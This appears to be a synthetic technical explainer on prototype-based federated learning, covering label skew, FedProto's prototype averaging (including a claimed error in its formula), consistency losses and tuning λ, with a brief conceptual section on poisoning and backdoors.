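# Prototype-based federated learning: sharing class averages instead of model weights, and how it can be poisoned

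## Federated learning when clients hold different classes

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with the devices or organisations that collected it. Each participant, called a client, trains on its own data and sends a summary of the result to a central server, which combines the summaries and sends the combination back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since the photographs people take and the messages they type are useful training data and also private. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks on federated learning systems, Google has since used the technique for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for rating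 the credit of small enterprises.

In most federated learning, clients share all of their model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In prototype-based federated learning, they instead share one average feature vector per class. This method is mainly used when clients hold different classes of data, because averaging weights works badly in that case.

### One round of federated averaging

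The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset of clients (10% of them in most of the paper's experiments) and sends each one the current weights $w_t$. Each chosen client runs stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that reduce prediction error, for one or more passes over its own data. It then returns its changed weights $w^k_{t+1}$. The server averages what comes back, weighting client $k$ by its number of training examples $n_k$ out of a total of $n$:

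$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two neural networks trained to classify digits. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it fitted the full training set better than either network did. This is why every round of FedAvg begins by giving all the chosen clients the same model.

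The averaging is easiest to justify when each client's data is a random sample from one common pool. Statisticians call such data IID (independent and identically distributed), and client datasets that do not follow one common distribution are non-IID. McMahan and colleagues tested both cases on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 clients holding 600 images each. They shuffled the images for the IID case and sorted them by digit for the non-IID case, so that most non-IID clients had only two digits. With five local passes per round and batches of ten images, a small convolutional network reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the shuffled data and after 229 rounds on the sorted data. They took the result on sorted data as a sign of robustness, because the method still reached 99%. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, training took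 fewer rounds on the non-IID version than on the shuffled one (41 against 192), so whether non-IID data is a problem depends on how the clients differ.

### Label skew

Clients can differ in how much data they have, what the same class looks like, or which classes they hold. The last difference is called label skew. For example, some clients may have many handwritten 4s and others none, even though a 4 looks much the same everywhere. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, lists these and other differences, and notes that most experiments with artificial non-IID data use label skew. Real datasets probably mix several of these differences.

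Label skew is also the most damaging kind. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) compared FedAvg with three of its successors, and all four did worst under label skew, with the lowest accuracy where each client held a single class. Unequal amounts of data made little difference to FedAvg. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) had already measured the loss in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, comparing FedAvg on ten clients with ordinary centralised training. With one class per client, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on MNIST, 51 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 55 on a set of ten spoken keywords. With two classes per client, the losses were at most about 2, 16 and 15 points.

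Recent measurements also show accuracy falling as label skew grows. Researchers usually create label skew by dividing each class among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, where a smaller α means more skew. In *WHERE to Generate Matters*, Lee, Park and Lee (2026) trained a modern image network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. FedAvg reached 67.47% accuracy at α = 0.3, 55.52% at α = 0.1 and 39.16% at α = 0.05. SCAFFOLD, which corrects each client's updates for their drift away from the common direction, did much better than FedAvg at α = 0.3 (75.28%) but slightly worse at α = 0.05 (38.39%).

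Zhao and colleagues explained the loss of accuracy by the distance between each client's mix of classes and the overall mix. This distance is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute difference between a class's share at the client and its share in the whole population. If ten classes are equally common, a client that holds only one of them differs by 0.9 on that class and by 0.1 on each of the other nine, which gives a distance of 1.8. They proved an upper bound on how far the averaged weights can be from those of centralised training, and the bound grows with this distance, the learning rate and the number of local steps between averages. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy was 81% at distance 0, 74% at 1.44 and 44% at 1.8, so most of the loss occurs when clients hold only one or two classes each.

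### Where the average goes wrong

A classification network has two parts. The feature extractor is the layers that turn an input, such as an image, into a feature vector $h$, a list of perhaps 50 or 500 numbers. The decision head is the final layer or layers that turn the feature vector into a class prediction. In the simplest head, each class $c$ has one weight vector $w_c$. The head takes the dot product of $w_c$ and $h$ to get a score for the class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to one.

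Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, wrote out what one training step with learning rate $\eta$ does to $w_c$:

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta \sum_{y=c} (1-p_c)\,h \;-\; \eta \sum_{y\neq c} p_c\,h$$

The first sum runs over examples of class $c$ and pulls $w_c$ towards their features. The second runs over all other examples and pushes $w_c$ away from theirs.

Suppose client A has images of the digits 2, 3 and 4, client B has images of 4 and 5, and the aim is one classifier for all four digits. Client A has no 5s, so the first sum is empty for $w_5$. Every step on client A pushes $w_5$ away from the features of 2s, 3s and 4s, and none pulls it toward the features of 5s. The same happens to $w_2$ and $w_3$ on client B. If A has 300 images and B has 200, the server's new $w_5$ is 60% A's vector and 40% B's, even though only B trained on 5s. Only $w_4$ is pulled toward its own class on both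 clients. The feature extractors also drift apart, because A's learns to separate 2s from 3s and B's does not.

Li and colleagues trained a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. After a single pass over the data, the weight vectors of the two missing classes were almost identical, so the head could barely distinguish them. In a demonstration with two clients, one holding digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, FedAvg shrank the missing classes' vectors towards zero. A client can therefore download an averaged model that fits its data worse than the model it had just trained.

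Park, Yeo and Lee (2025), in *OvA-LP*, offer some evidence of how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the head and how much from the extractor. They froze the feature extractor of a large pretrained image model so that it could not drift, and trained only the head, with 100 clients and extreme label skew on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes). With a softmax head, the system kept 56.3% of the accuracy it reached on IID data. When they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so that the classes no longer competed for probability, it kept 95.4%. Most of the remaining harm seems to come from the head, at least where a good extractor exists beforehand.

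### Class prototypes

Describing a class by an average comes from few-shot learning, where a classifier must recognise new classes from a handful of examples each. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) passed these examples through a feature extractor and used the mean of the resulting vectors as the prototype of the class. A new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. This avoids retraining the whole network on a few images, which would overfit badly. On miniImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, the method achieved 68.2% accuracy in choosing among five new classes with five examples of each, compared with 60.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

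The method depends on a feature space in which each class forms one cluster around its mean, and Snell and colleagues trained their extractor to produce such a space. It also depends on the choice of distance measure. A cluster's mean minimizes the total squared Euclidean distance to its members, but not the total cosine distance, and Euclidean distance did substantially better in their tests.

They also showed how close a prototype is to a row of the decision head. Write $c_k$ for the prototype of class $k$ and expand the squared distance:

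$$-\|h-c_k\|^2 = -h\cdot h + 2\,c_k\cdot h - c_k\cdot c_k$$

The term $h\cdot h$ is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining terms form a linear score with weight vector $2c_k$ and a constant, like an ordinary decision head. Prototypes and decision-head weights differ under label skew because a client computes each prototype only from examples of that class. A client with no 5s therefore produces no prototype for 5, whereas in FedAvg it sends a bad $w_5$ that the server includes in the average.

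### Exchanging prototypes instead of weights

*FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI 2022) introduced federated learning by prototype exchange. Its example uses the same two clients, one holding classes 2, 3 and 4 and the other holding classes 4 and 5. Each client sends the server the mean feature vector of each class it holds, called a local prototype. The server averages these class by class into global prototypes and returns them. Each client then continues training its own model, with an added penalty on the distance between its class means and the global ones.

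Clients send much less data when they share prototypes instead of model weights. In the MNIST network that Tan and colleagues used, a prototype has 50 numbers and the whole model has 21,500 weights. Client A would send 150 numbers per round and client B 100, whereas each would send 21,500 with FedAvg.

The clients' networks can also differ. FedAvg has to add weights position by position, which is impossible if one client's layers are wider than another's. Prototypes only need the same length, so a phone can run a smaller extractor than a hospital server. Tan and colleagues tested fairly minor differences of this kind, such as convolutional layers with 18, 20 or 22 channels.

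Clients don't need to hold the same classes. If client A holds classes 2, 3 and 4 and client B holds 4 and 5, the server averages their prototypes for 4 and passes on A's prototypes for 2 and 3 and B's for 5. A new client can start from any pretrained extractor whose feature vectors have the right length, download the prototypes for its own classes, and fine-tune.

Sharing weights requires every client to run the same architecture and transmit every parameter. Sharing model outputs allows different architectures, but the clients have to exchange their predictions on a common public dataset. Tan and colleagues point out that accuracy can drop sharply when that dataset differs much from the clients' own data. *FedCC* (2026) tries to improve output sharing under label skew.

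The main difference is that FedAvg produces one classifier for all clients, whereas FedProto leaves each client with a personal model fitted to its own data, and the server only ever holds a set of class vectors. This makes FedProto a form of what Rahman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern Recognition Tasks with Personalized Federated Learning*, call personalised federated learning. Personal models can make sense when a client only ever has data from a few classes. Li and colleagues trained one network on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and others on subsets of them. On a subset's own classes, the specialised network was more accurate, and its advantage was larger for smaller subsets. But a personal model that separates three digits has an easier task than a global model that separates ten, so their accuracy figures are comparable only if both are evaluated on the same test.

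The name "prototype-based" now also covers systems that give up some of these advantages. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *FedHPro* that FedProto and two later methods performed poorly in their tests when clients exchanged only prototypes. For their main comparisons, they therefore used versions of all three that also send model weights. These versions need a common architecture and send at least as much data as FedAvg. Anyone auditing a prototype-based system should first find out whether its clients also share model weights.

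### Poisoning

In both designs the server must rely on what the clients send. In untargeted poisoning, a malicious client tampers with its data or submissions to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input carries a particular trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed limit. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label.

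Federated learning is attractive because the server never sees the training data, but this also leaves it open to both. The server cannot check whether the labels are right or whether some images carry a trigger, and it does not monitor the training either. A malicious client can follow the protocol on doctored data, or skip the training and make up its submission. McMahan and colleagues mentioned corrupted updates in the original paper but set them aside as beyond its scope.

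Label skew weakens the obvious defence of comparing clients with one another and discarding outliers, because honest clients with different classes send different things. With prototypes, the server has to compare clients class by class, and there may be very few clients with a given class. In the two-client example, the server can compare two prototypes for the digit 4, but it has only one each for 2, 3 and 5. With nothing to compare these against, it must either use them or go without.

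## Computing class prototypes and averaging them on the server

In each round, a client trains its own model, then runs its samples through the feature extractor to compute its local prototypes. It sends these to the server with their class labels and, in some systems, the number of samples averaged into each one. The server returns the global prototypes for the next round.

No global prototypes exist in the first round, so clients have to begin with ordinary classification training. The FedProto client in OpenFGL, an open-source library for federated learning, uses its default loss in the first round and adds the prototype term afterwards.

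Write $D_{k,c}$ for client $k$'s samples of class $c$, $n_{k,c}$ for their number and $f_k$ for the client's feature extractor. The local prototype, as Tan and colleagues define it, is

$$P_{k,c} = \frac{1}{n_{k,c}} \sum_{x \in D_{k,c}} f_k(x)$$

The sum includes every sample labeled $c$, whether or not the client's model classifies it correctly. This step does not use the decision head.

For the server's step, let $S_c$ be the set of class holders, meaning the clients that submit a prototype for class $c$. The global prototype is

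$$\bar P_c = \sum_{k \in S_c} a_{k,c}\, P_{k,c}, \qquad \sum_{k \in S_c} a_{k,c} = 1$$

The weights $a_{k,c}$ can be each client's share of the samples, or they can all be equal. Either way, they must add up to one for the result to be an average.

A client without class $c$ should send nothing for it, because a vector of zeros would pull the average toward the origin. For example, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested *FedRFQ*, a variant of FedProto, with 20 clients that each held four of the ten MNIST digits on average, so each digit was held by an average of eight clients. If eight clients held a digit, the other twelve sent zeros for it, and the server took a plain mean over all 20, the result would be only 40% as long as the mean of the eight real prototypes.

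If only one client has examples of a class, the global prototype for that class is the same as the client's local one. The client gets back its own vector from the previous round and learns nothing about the class from the others. If the server picks a random subset of clients each round, as in FedAvg, it may receive no prototype for some class. It then has to reuse the old one or leave the class out for that round.

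### Layer and vector length

Clients usually compute prototypes from the output of the penultimate layer, the last one before the decision head. *Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Sparse Prototypes in Resource-Constrained Environments* (Lee and Choi) defines prototypes as mean activations in that layer. *FedTGP* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method, FedDistill, which averages logits instead. Logits are the class scores that the head produces before softmax. A logit vector has one number per class (ten for MNIST), so clients that use the same list of classes automatically produce vectors of the same length.

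Logits include scores for classes the client lacks, and those scores come from the rows of the classification head that label skew distorts most. Penultimate-layer features avoid this problem because they are computed before the head, although label skew still affects the feature extractor.

All prototypes must have the same length, so a client whose extractor produces outputs of a different length needs an extra layer to convert them. The network usually determines the length, which is 50 for the small MNIST network and 512 for ResNet18, a standard image network that Yan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

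### Batches, full passes and small classes

The formula for a local prototype uses all of a client's samples of the class, but the algorithm listing in Tan and colleagues computes prototypes from each batch during training. The two results can differ a lot. In the MNIST settings that Tan and colleagues published with their code, a client holds three classes on average, with about 100 samples of each, and trains in batches of four. Such a batch contains 1.3 samples of a given class on average, and about one batch in five contains none.

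Batch averages are good enough for the training loss, which the client computes many times. After training, the client should make a separate pass over its full data to compute the vector it sends to the server. Yan and colleagues' clients compute the loss on random subsets but average over all samples of a class before sending. The OpenFGL client also updates its prototypes after local training.

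A client could avoid this extra pass by adding up feature vectors as it trains, but the sum would mix outputs from early and late versions of the extractor. The separate pass takes little compute because it needs no gradients, and little memory because the client stores only a running sum and a count for each class. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) should be off, or the same data will give a different prototype each time.

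Even a full pass over the client's data gives a noisy prototype when the class has few samples. If one coordinate of the feature vector has standard deviation $\sigma$ within the class, the mean of $n$ independent samples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $\sigma/10$ with 100 samples and $\sigma/2$ with four. With one sample, the prototype is that sample's feature vector, which is also a privacy problem. A system can require a minimum number of samples before a client sends a prototype, but it may then lose rare classes altogether. Alternatively, it can accept prototypes from small classes and give them less weight.

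### Weighted and unweighted averages

Suppose three clients hold a class, with 60, 30 and 10 samples, and their local prototypes are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 4). Weighting by sample count gives

$$0.6\,(2,0) + 0.3\,(0,3) + 0.1\,(4,4) = (1.6,\ 1.3)$$

The plain mean is (2, 2.33). It lies closer to (4, 4) because the smallest client now has a third of the weight instead of a tenth.

The main argument for sample weights is that they recover the centralised result when all clients have the same extractor $f$. Write $N_c$ for the total number of samples of class $c$. Then

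$$\sum_{k \in S_c} \frac{n_{k,c}}{N_c} \cdot \frac{1}{n_{k,c}} \sum_{x \in D_{k,c}} f(x) = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{k \in S_c} \sum_{x \in D_{k,c}} f(x)$$

The right-hand side is the mean over all the samples, as if one computer held them. But in FedProto every client has its own extractor, so there is no single function $f$, and the argument holds only to the extent that the extractors agree. Zhang and colleagues object that weighting by sample count gives the most influence to the prototype of a client with a lot of data, even though that client may have a poor extractor.

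The better choice depends on how much clients differ. Suppose each client's true class mean deviates from a common centre by a random amount with variance $\tau^2$, and samples vary around the client's own mean with variance $\sigma^2$. For one coordinate in the three-client example, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{weighted: } 0.01\,\sigma^2 + 0.46\,\tau^2 \qquad\quad \text{plain: } 0.0167\,\sigma^2 + 0.33\,\tau^2$$

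The weighted mean has less sampling noise, but the plain mean depends less on the peculiarities of the largest client. The plain mean is more accurate once $\tau^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2/19$, so even fairly small differences between clients favor it. Sampling noise matters even less when each client has thousands of samples. Weighting by sample count is therefore most useful when some clients have only a handful of samples and the extractors are similar.

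Weighting also requires clients to tell the server how many samples of each class they have. Zhang and colleagues consider this a leak of private information. The server cannot check these counts, so a client can overstate its own to gain influence.

Published results give little guidance on which average works better. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, every client has about 100 samples per class, so the two averages are almost identical. The FedProto server in fluke, another open-source library, offers both through a switch called "weighted", which is on by default.

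### An error in FedProto's formula

Equation 6 in the FedProto paper defines the global prototype in a way that matches neither average. With $m_c$ for the number of class holders, it reads

$$\bar P_c = \frac{1}{m_c} \sum_{k \in S_c} \frac{n_{k,c}}{N_c}\, P_{k,c}$$

The fractions $n_{k,c}/N_c$ add up to one, so the sum is already the weighted mean. Dividing it by $m_c$ shrinks the result by that factor. In the three-client example, equation 6 gives (0.53, 0.43), a third of the correct value, (1.6, 1.3).

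The extra division is probably a slip, since the convergence proof in Tan and colleagues' appendix uses weights that add up to one. The formula would also be correct if $N_c$ meant the average number of samples per client holding the class, instead of the total. But later papers, including those by Yan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues (2026), copy the formula and explicitly define $N_c$ as the total.

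A program that followed the formula literally would divide each class's average prototype by the number of clients holding that class. A prototype with one holder would keep its full length, while one with eight would shrink to an eighth. The vectors would still point in the right directions, so a system that compares prototypes by cosine similarity would be unaffected. But FedProto uses Euclidean distance, so its clients would train toward targets too close to the origin. Their next prototypes would probably be shorter, and the server would then divide those again. The classification loss works against this, so how far the features shrink would depend on the strength of the prototype term. In FedRFQ, the server also uses this average as its reference point for filtering out falsified prototypes, so honest prototypes could appear further from it than they should.

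Developers and auditors can test a system's averaging function on the three-client example. If the function returns (1.6, 1.3), it weights by sample count. If it returns (2, 2.33), it takes the plain mean, and if it returns (0.53, 0.43), it contains the error.

### Extractors with different feature spaces

A correctly computed average is useful only if each position in the vector represents roughly the same feature at every client, which equal vector length does not guarantee. Suppose clients A and B both hold the digits 4 and 5 and have extractors with two outputs. Client A's prototypes are (3, 0) for 4 and (0, 3) for 5. Client B has learned the same features in the opposite order, so its prototypes are (0, 3) for 4 and (3, 0) for 5. Each client classifies perfectly because its head has adapted to its own order. But the server's average is (1.5, 1.5) for both digits, so the global prototypes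 no longer distinguish them.

Real extractors are unlikely to conflict this neatly, but weaker conflicts seem to occur. Zhang and colleagues measured the margin of each class, the distance from its prototype to the nearest prototype of another class. In FedProto on CIFAR-10, the margins between global prototypes were smaller than the largest margin any client had for the same class. An average will normally fall short of the maximum even when clients broadly agree, but the result does show that clients with well-separated classes receive targets that are closer together than their own prototypes.

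Yan and colleagues describe a related problem they call prototype failure, in which a class's global prototype can be closer to a client's prototype for a different class than to that client's prototype for the same class. When they clustered the prototypes, they found that those of different classes could be too similar for distance to identify the class reliably.

Averaging prototypes works better when clients start from the same model, as does averaging weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yan and colleagues, every client began with the same ResNet18, pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, so their feature spaces matched before the first exchange. Clients with different architectures cannot start from identical weights, so they depend more on the later training, in which each client moves its features toward the global prototypes. The first few averages may then be poor targets,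 and the averaging step does not correct them.

Wang and colleagues compared global prototypes with centralised ones, obtained by training on all clients' samples together. They used four collections of digit images in different styles, such as handwriting and house numbers. FedProto's averages were further from the centralised prototypes than were vectors that the server had learned from the clients' gradients. The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because two separately trained networks can arrange the same features differently, as A and B do above. The change in accuracy is more convincing evidence. Accuracy rose from 80.41% to 81.75% when they replaced the averages in FedProto's training loss with the learned vectors.

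### Communication cost

The number of values a client uploads is the vector length times the number of classes it holds, plus one count per class if the server weights by sample size. It doesn't depend on the number of layers in the client's network. For 20 clients on MNIST, Tan and colleagues report a total of 4,000 numbers per round with FedProto, compared with 430,000 with FedAvg. These totals match 20 clients each sending a 50-number vector for each of four classes with FedProto, or a 21,500-number model with FedAvg.

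Yan and colleagues give totals for three datasets, including FEMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. All are for 20 clients:

| Dataset | FedAvg, numbers per round | FedProto | FedRFQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 430,000 | 4,000 | 1,920 |
| FEMNIST | 16,000,000 | 4,000 | 1,920 |
| CIFAR-10 | 235,000,000 | 41,000 | 19,700 |

The saving is greatest on CIFAR-10 because ResNet18 has nearly 12 million weights. At four bytes per number, each client uploads about 8 kilobytes per round instead of 47 megabytes. FedProto also needed fewer rounds in these tests. On MNIST it took 100 rounds, while FedAvg took 150. That comes to 400,000 numbers in total for FedProto and 64.5 million for FedAvg.

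The totals seem to count only uploads. If the server returns all ten MNIST prototypes to every client, the download adds 10,000 numbers per round, more than twice the upload. FedAvg's download adds 430,000. Counting both directions, FedProto sends about 61 times less data than FedAvg on MNIST, compared with 108 times less for uploads alone.

FedRFQ roughly halves the amount of data sent again by shortening the vectors. It arranges each feature vector as a two-dimensional grid, slides a small window across it and replaces the values in the window with a weighted sum that favours the largest ones. For MNIST, this works out at 24 numbers per prototype instead of 50. FedRFQ's accuracy on MNIST was 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points higher than FedProto's in all six settings that Yan and colleagues tested. This is a little surprising, because the outputs of a fully connected layer have no natural order,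 so the choice of which ones share a window is arbitrary. Fifty numbers may be more than are needed to distinguish ten digits.

Lee and Choi point out that prototypes save less communication as the vectors get longer and the number of classes grows. A client with 1,000 classes and 512 numbers per prototype, for example, would send 512,000 numbers per round. That is about 23 times fewer than in a full ResNet18, whereas the ratio on CIFAR-10 was over 5,000. Lee and Choi's system, TinyProto, reduces the amount sent by making the prototypes sparse.

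## Training each client's model toward the global prototypes

Once a client has the global prototypes, it trains its own model for another round by minimising the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal L_{\text{cons}}$$

The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is small when the decision head gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The consistency loss grows with the distance between the client's features and the global prototypes of the same classes. The weight λ sets how much the consistency loss counts relative to the classification loss. At λ = 0, the prototypes have no effect and the client trains alone.

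The global prototypes stay fixed while the clients train and change only when the server averages the next set of local prototypes. Each client therefore trains toward targets from the previous round.

### Three forms of the consistency loss

In the main text of the FedProto paper, Tan and colleagues measure the distance between class means. For each class the client holds, they take the distance $d$ from its local prototype to the global one, and add these up:

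$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}} = \sum_c d(P_{k,c},\, \bar P_c)$$

They use Euclidean distance, but mention that other measures would work, such as the sum of absolute differences.

Many implementations instead measure the distance from each sample's feature vector to the global prototype, and average over samples. This per-sample form is older than prototype-based federated learning. *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as "center loss" for ordinary training on one computer, with one learned centre per person. OpenFGL's FedProto client uses it, and so does *Closing the Alignment-Maturity Gap in Federated Prototype Learning* (Casado-Diez, Dopico-Castro and colleagues, 2026). Tan and colleagues also switch to it for the convergence proof in their appendix.

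A third option is to compare only the prototypes' directions. *PPFPL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a system designed to resist poisoning, uses one minus the cosine similarity between the local and global prototypes, averaged over classes.

With squared distances, the per-sample form equals the class-mean form plus the spread within the class. To see this, write $m$ for the client's class mean and split each sample's deviation from the global prototype into two parts:

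$$f(x) - \bar P = \big(f(x) - m\big) + \big(m - \bar P\big)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the $n$ samples gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

$$\frac1n \sum_x \|f(x) - \bar P\|^2 = \|m - \bar P\|^2 + \frac1n \sum_x \|f(x) - m\|^2$$

Suppose a client has two samples of a class, with features (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the global prototype is (2, 0). The class mean lies exactly on the global prototype, so the class-mean loss is 0. Each sample is 2 away from the prototype, so the per-sample loss is 4, all of it spread. The table adds three other cases with the same global prototype:

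| Features of the two samples | Class means, squared | Per sample, squared | One minus cosine of the means |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) and (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) and (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 2) and (0, 2) | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The two squared forms also affect individual samples differently. The class-mean form pushes every sample of a class in the same direction by the same amount, so it can shift a cluster but doesn't directly change its width. The per-sample form pulls each sample toward the prototype separately, which also shrinks the cluster. In the first row of the table, it would move the two samples toward each other.

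Center loss was designed to shrink the clusters. Wen and colleagues tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Accuracy rose from 97.37% with the classification loss alone to 99.28% with center loss added. In a federated system, tighter clusters also make the local prototypes less noisy. The drawback is that a class may have real variety. A client whose 4s come in two handwriting styles has to map both to a single point, even if its decision head could already recognise both.

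In practice the two forms are often closer than the formulas suggest, because clients compute the loss on small batches. If a batch contains $b$ samples of a class, the expected squared distance from the batch mean to the global prototype is about

$$\|m - \bar P\|^2 + \frac{1}{b}\cdot\text{spread}$$

With $b = 1$, this is the per-sample loss. Tan and colleagues give a batch size of eight in their paper, though the MNIST settings published with their code use four. With eight samples from three equally common classes, a batch has fewer than three of each class on average, and about 46% of the spread remains in the loss. The loss comes close to the pure class-mean form only if a client's batches contain many samples of each class.

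The cosine form ignores the vectors' lengths, as the third row of the table shows. This suits PPFPL, whose clients scale every prototype to length one before sending it. The cosine form also limits how hard a distant prototype can pull, because the pull depends on the angle between the two vectors and is strongest when they are at right angles, whereas with squared distance it grows in proportion to the distance.

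### How the gradient reaches the feature extractor

In each training step, a client computes both losses on a batch and works backwards to find how each weight should change. For one sample of class $y$ with feature vector $h$, the per-sample squared form gives this gradient at $h$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h} = \sum_c p_c\, w_c - w_y + 2\lambda\,(h - \bar P_y)$$

The first two terms come from the classification loss and depend on the head's weight vectors $w_c$. The last term comes from the consistency loss. The client backpropagates the sum through the extractor and updates the extractor's weights so that $h$ moves against the gradient.

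Suppose a client holds the digits 4 and 5, its head has $w_4 = (1, 0)$ and $w_5 = (0, 1)$, and an image of a 4 produces $h = (1, 1)$. Both scores are 1, so the model gives each digit a probability of 0.5. If the global prototype for 4 is (3, 1), the gradient is

$$(-0.5,\ 0.5) + \lambda\,(-4,\ 0)$$

The classification loss moves the feature toward $w_4$ and away from $w_5$, while the consistency loss moves it straight toward (3, 1). The consistency pull is nearly six times as strong as the classification pull at λ = 1 and a little over half as strong at λ = 0.1.

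The head's weights do not appear in the consistency loss, so that loss gives them no gradient. In the example, the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) for $w_4$ and (0.5, 0.5) for $w_5$ at any value of λ. Wen and colleagues' algorithm likewise updates the head from the classification loss alone. The prototypes can still affect the head indirectly. If the consistency loss moves the client's 4s to a new part of the feature space, the classification loss will train the head to recognise them there. But the client's own labels control that training. Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) identify this in *BAPFL* as an obstacle to planting backdoors through prototypes.

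In FedProto, the consistency loss covers only the classes that a client holds. OpenFGL's code loops over all classes and skips any the client has no training samples for. A client with the digits 2, 3 and 4 may therefore download the global prototype for 5, but its training doesn't use it. Its head still learns a bad $w_5$, as in FedAvg, but this does little harm if the client never has to classify a 5. Contrastive losses do use the prototypes of other classes, by pushing features away from them.

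A client can classify by nearest prototype instead of with the head. The consistency loss then affects predictions more directly, since it trains features to lie near the right prototype. In tests by Casado-Diez and colleagues, the choice made little difference for FedProto. On CIFAR-10 with about three classes per client, its accuracy was 89.04% with the head and 89.84% with nearest prototypes. Their own system, FedSAP, adds a contrastive loss based on cosine similarity. It reached 92.68% with the head but only 86.98% with nearest prototypes. They suspect the gap arises because the added loss arranges features by angle, while the nearest-prototype rule uses Euclidean distance.

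If a client computes the consistency loss from stored local prototypes, the loss is a constant and has no effect on the weights, yet the program reports no error. The client has to compute the features or class means in the loss from the current batch, with gradient tracking on. OpenFGL correctly turns gradient tracking off when it computes the prototypes to send to the server, and uses features computed with tracking on in the loss. To check another implementation, an auditor can run one training step with the classification loss removed and weight decay (a routine shrinking of all weights) turned off. The extractor's weights should change and the head's should not.

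### Choosing λ

Tan and colleagues tested values of λ from 0 to 4 on FEMNIST, with about three classes per client and 100 samples per class. Average test accuracy rose sharply from λ = 0 to a peak at λ = 1, then fell by about 6 percentage points as λ increased further. The distance between local and global prototypes fell throughout. A small consistency loss is not evidence that sharing helps, because increasing λ can reduce both the distance and the accuracy.

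The best values in the grid search were 1 for MNIST and FEMNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value may be smaller partly because its prototypes are longer (512 numbers instead of 50), and a squared distance adds up the squared differences over all positions. The CIFAR-10 clients also started from a pretrained network, which could have reduced the need for a strong pull toward the global prototypes.

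These values do not carry over to other implementations, because the same λ can have very different effects depending on how the code scales the loss:

- **Vector length.** Xu, Tong and Huang (2023), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Feature Alignment and Classifier Collaboration*, divide the squared distance by the number of values in the vector, and OpenFGL's loss function does the same. For vectors of 512 numbers, λ = 1 in their version equals λ ≈ 0.002 in a version that does not divide.
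- **Number of classes.** OpenFGL adds up the losses of a client's classes, whereas PPFPL averages them. With a sum, a client that holds ten classes has a consistency loss about five times as large as a client that holds two, at the same average distance.
- **Squaring.** Zeng and colleagues use the plain distance without squaring it. Its pull on a sample has the same strength at any distance, whereas the pull of a squared distance doubles when the distance doubles.
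- **Size of the features.** If all features and prototypes become twice as long, squared distances become four times as large. Cosine similarity does not change.

Published weights for the alignment loss vary accordingly. *Prototype-Regularized Federated Learning for Cross-Domain Aspect Sentiment Triplet Extraction* (2026), which concerns finding opinions and their targets in text, reports that 0.002 worked best. Wen and colleagues used 0.003 for faces. They tried values from 0 to 0.1 and found that accuracy was poor at 0 but stable over a wide range above it, so the exact value may not matter much once the order of magnitude is right.

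A developer can first try coarsely spaced values of λ, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and then try values around the best one. The search should include zero because it shows what the clients achieve alone. Each client should measure accuracy on data that it keeps out of training, because both losses can fall on the training data while accuracy on new data gets worse. A smaller λ limits the influence of a poisoned prototype, so the value that gives honest clients the highest accuracy is not necessarily the best one to deploy.

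Recording the two losses separately during training helps in choosing λ. If λ is too small, the classification loss falls normally, but accuracy and the distance between local and global prototypes stay about the same as at λ = 0. If λ is too large, the distance falls quickly, but the classification loss stays higher than at λ = 0, even on the training data. The prototypes of different classes may also move closer together.

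In the extreme case, the classes collapse into one point. Wen and colleagues found that training with center loss alone shrank all the features and centres to zero. Such a collapse also reduces the consistency loss to zero, because the extractor gives the same output for every input. Only the classification loss discourages it. In federated training, the targets are fixed within a round, so a collapse would probably take several rounds, with the prototypes moving closer together each time.

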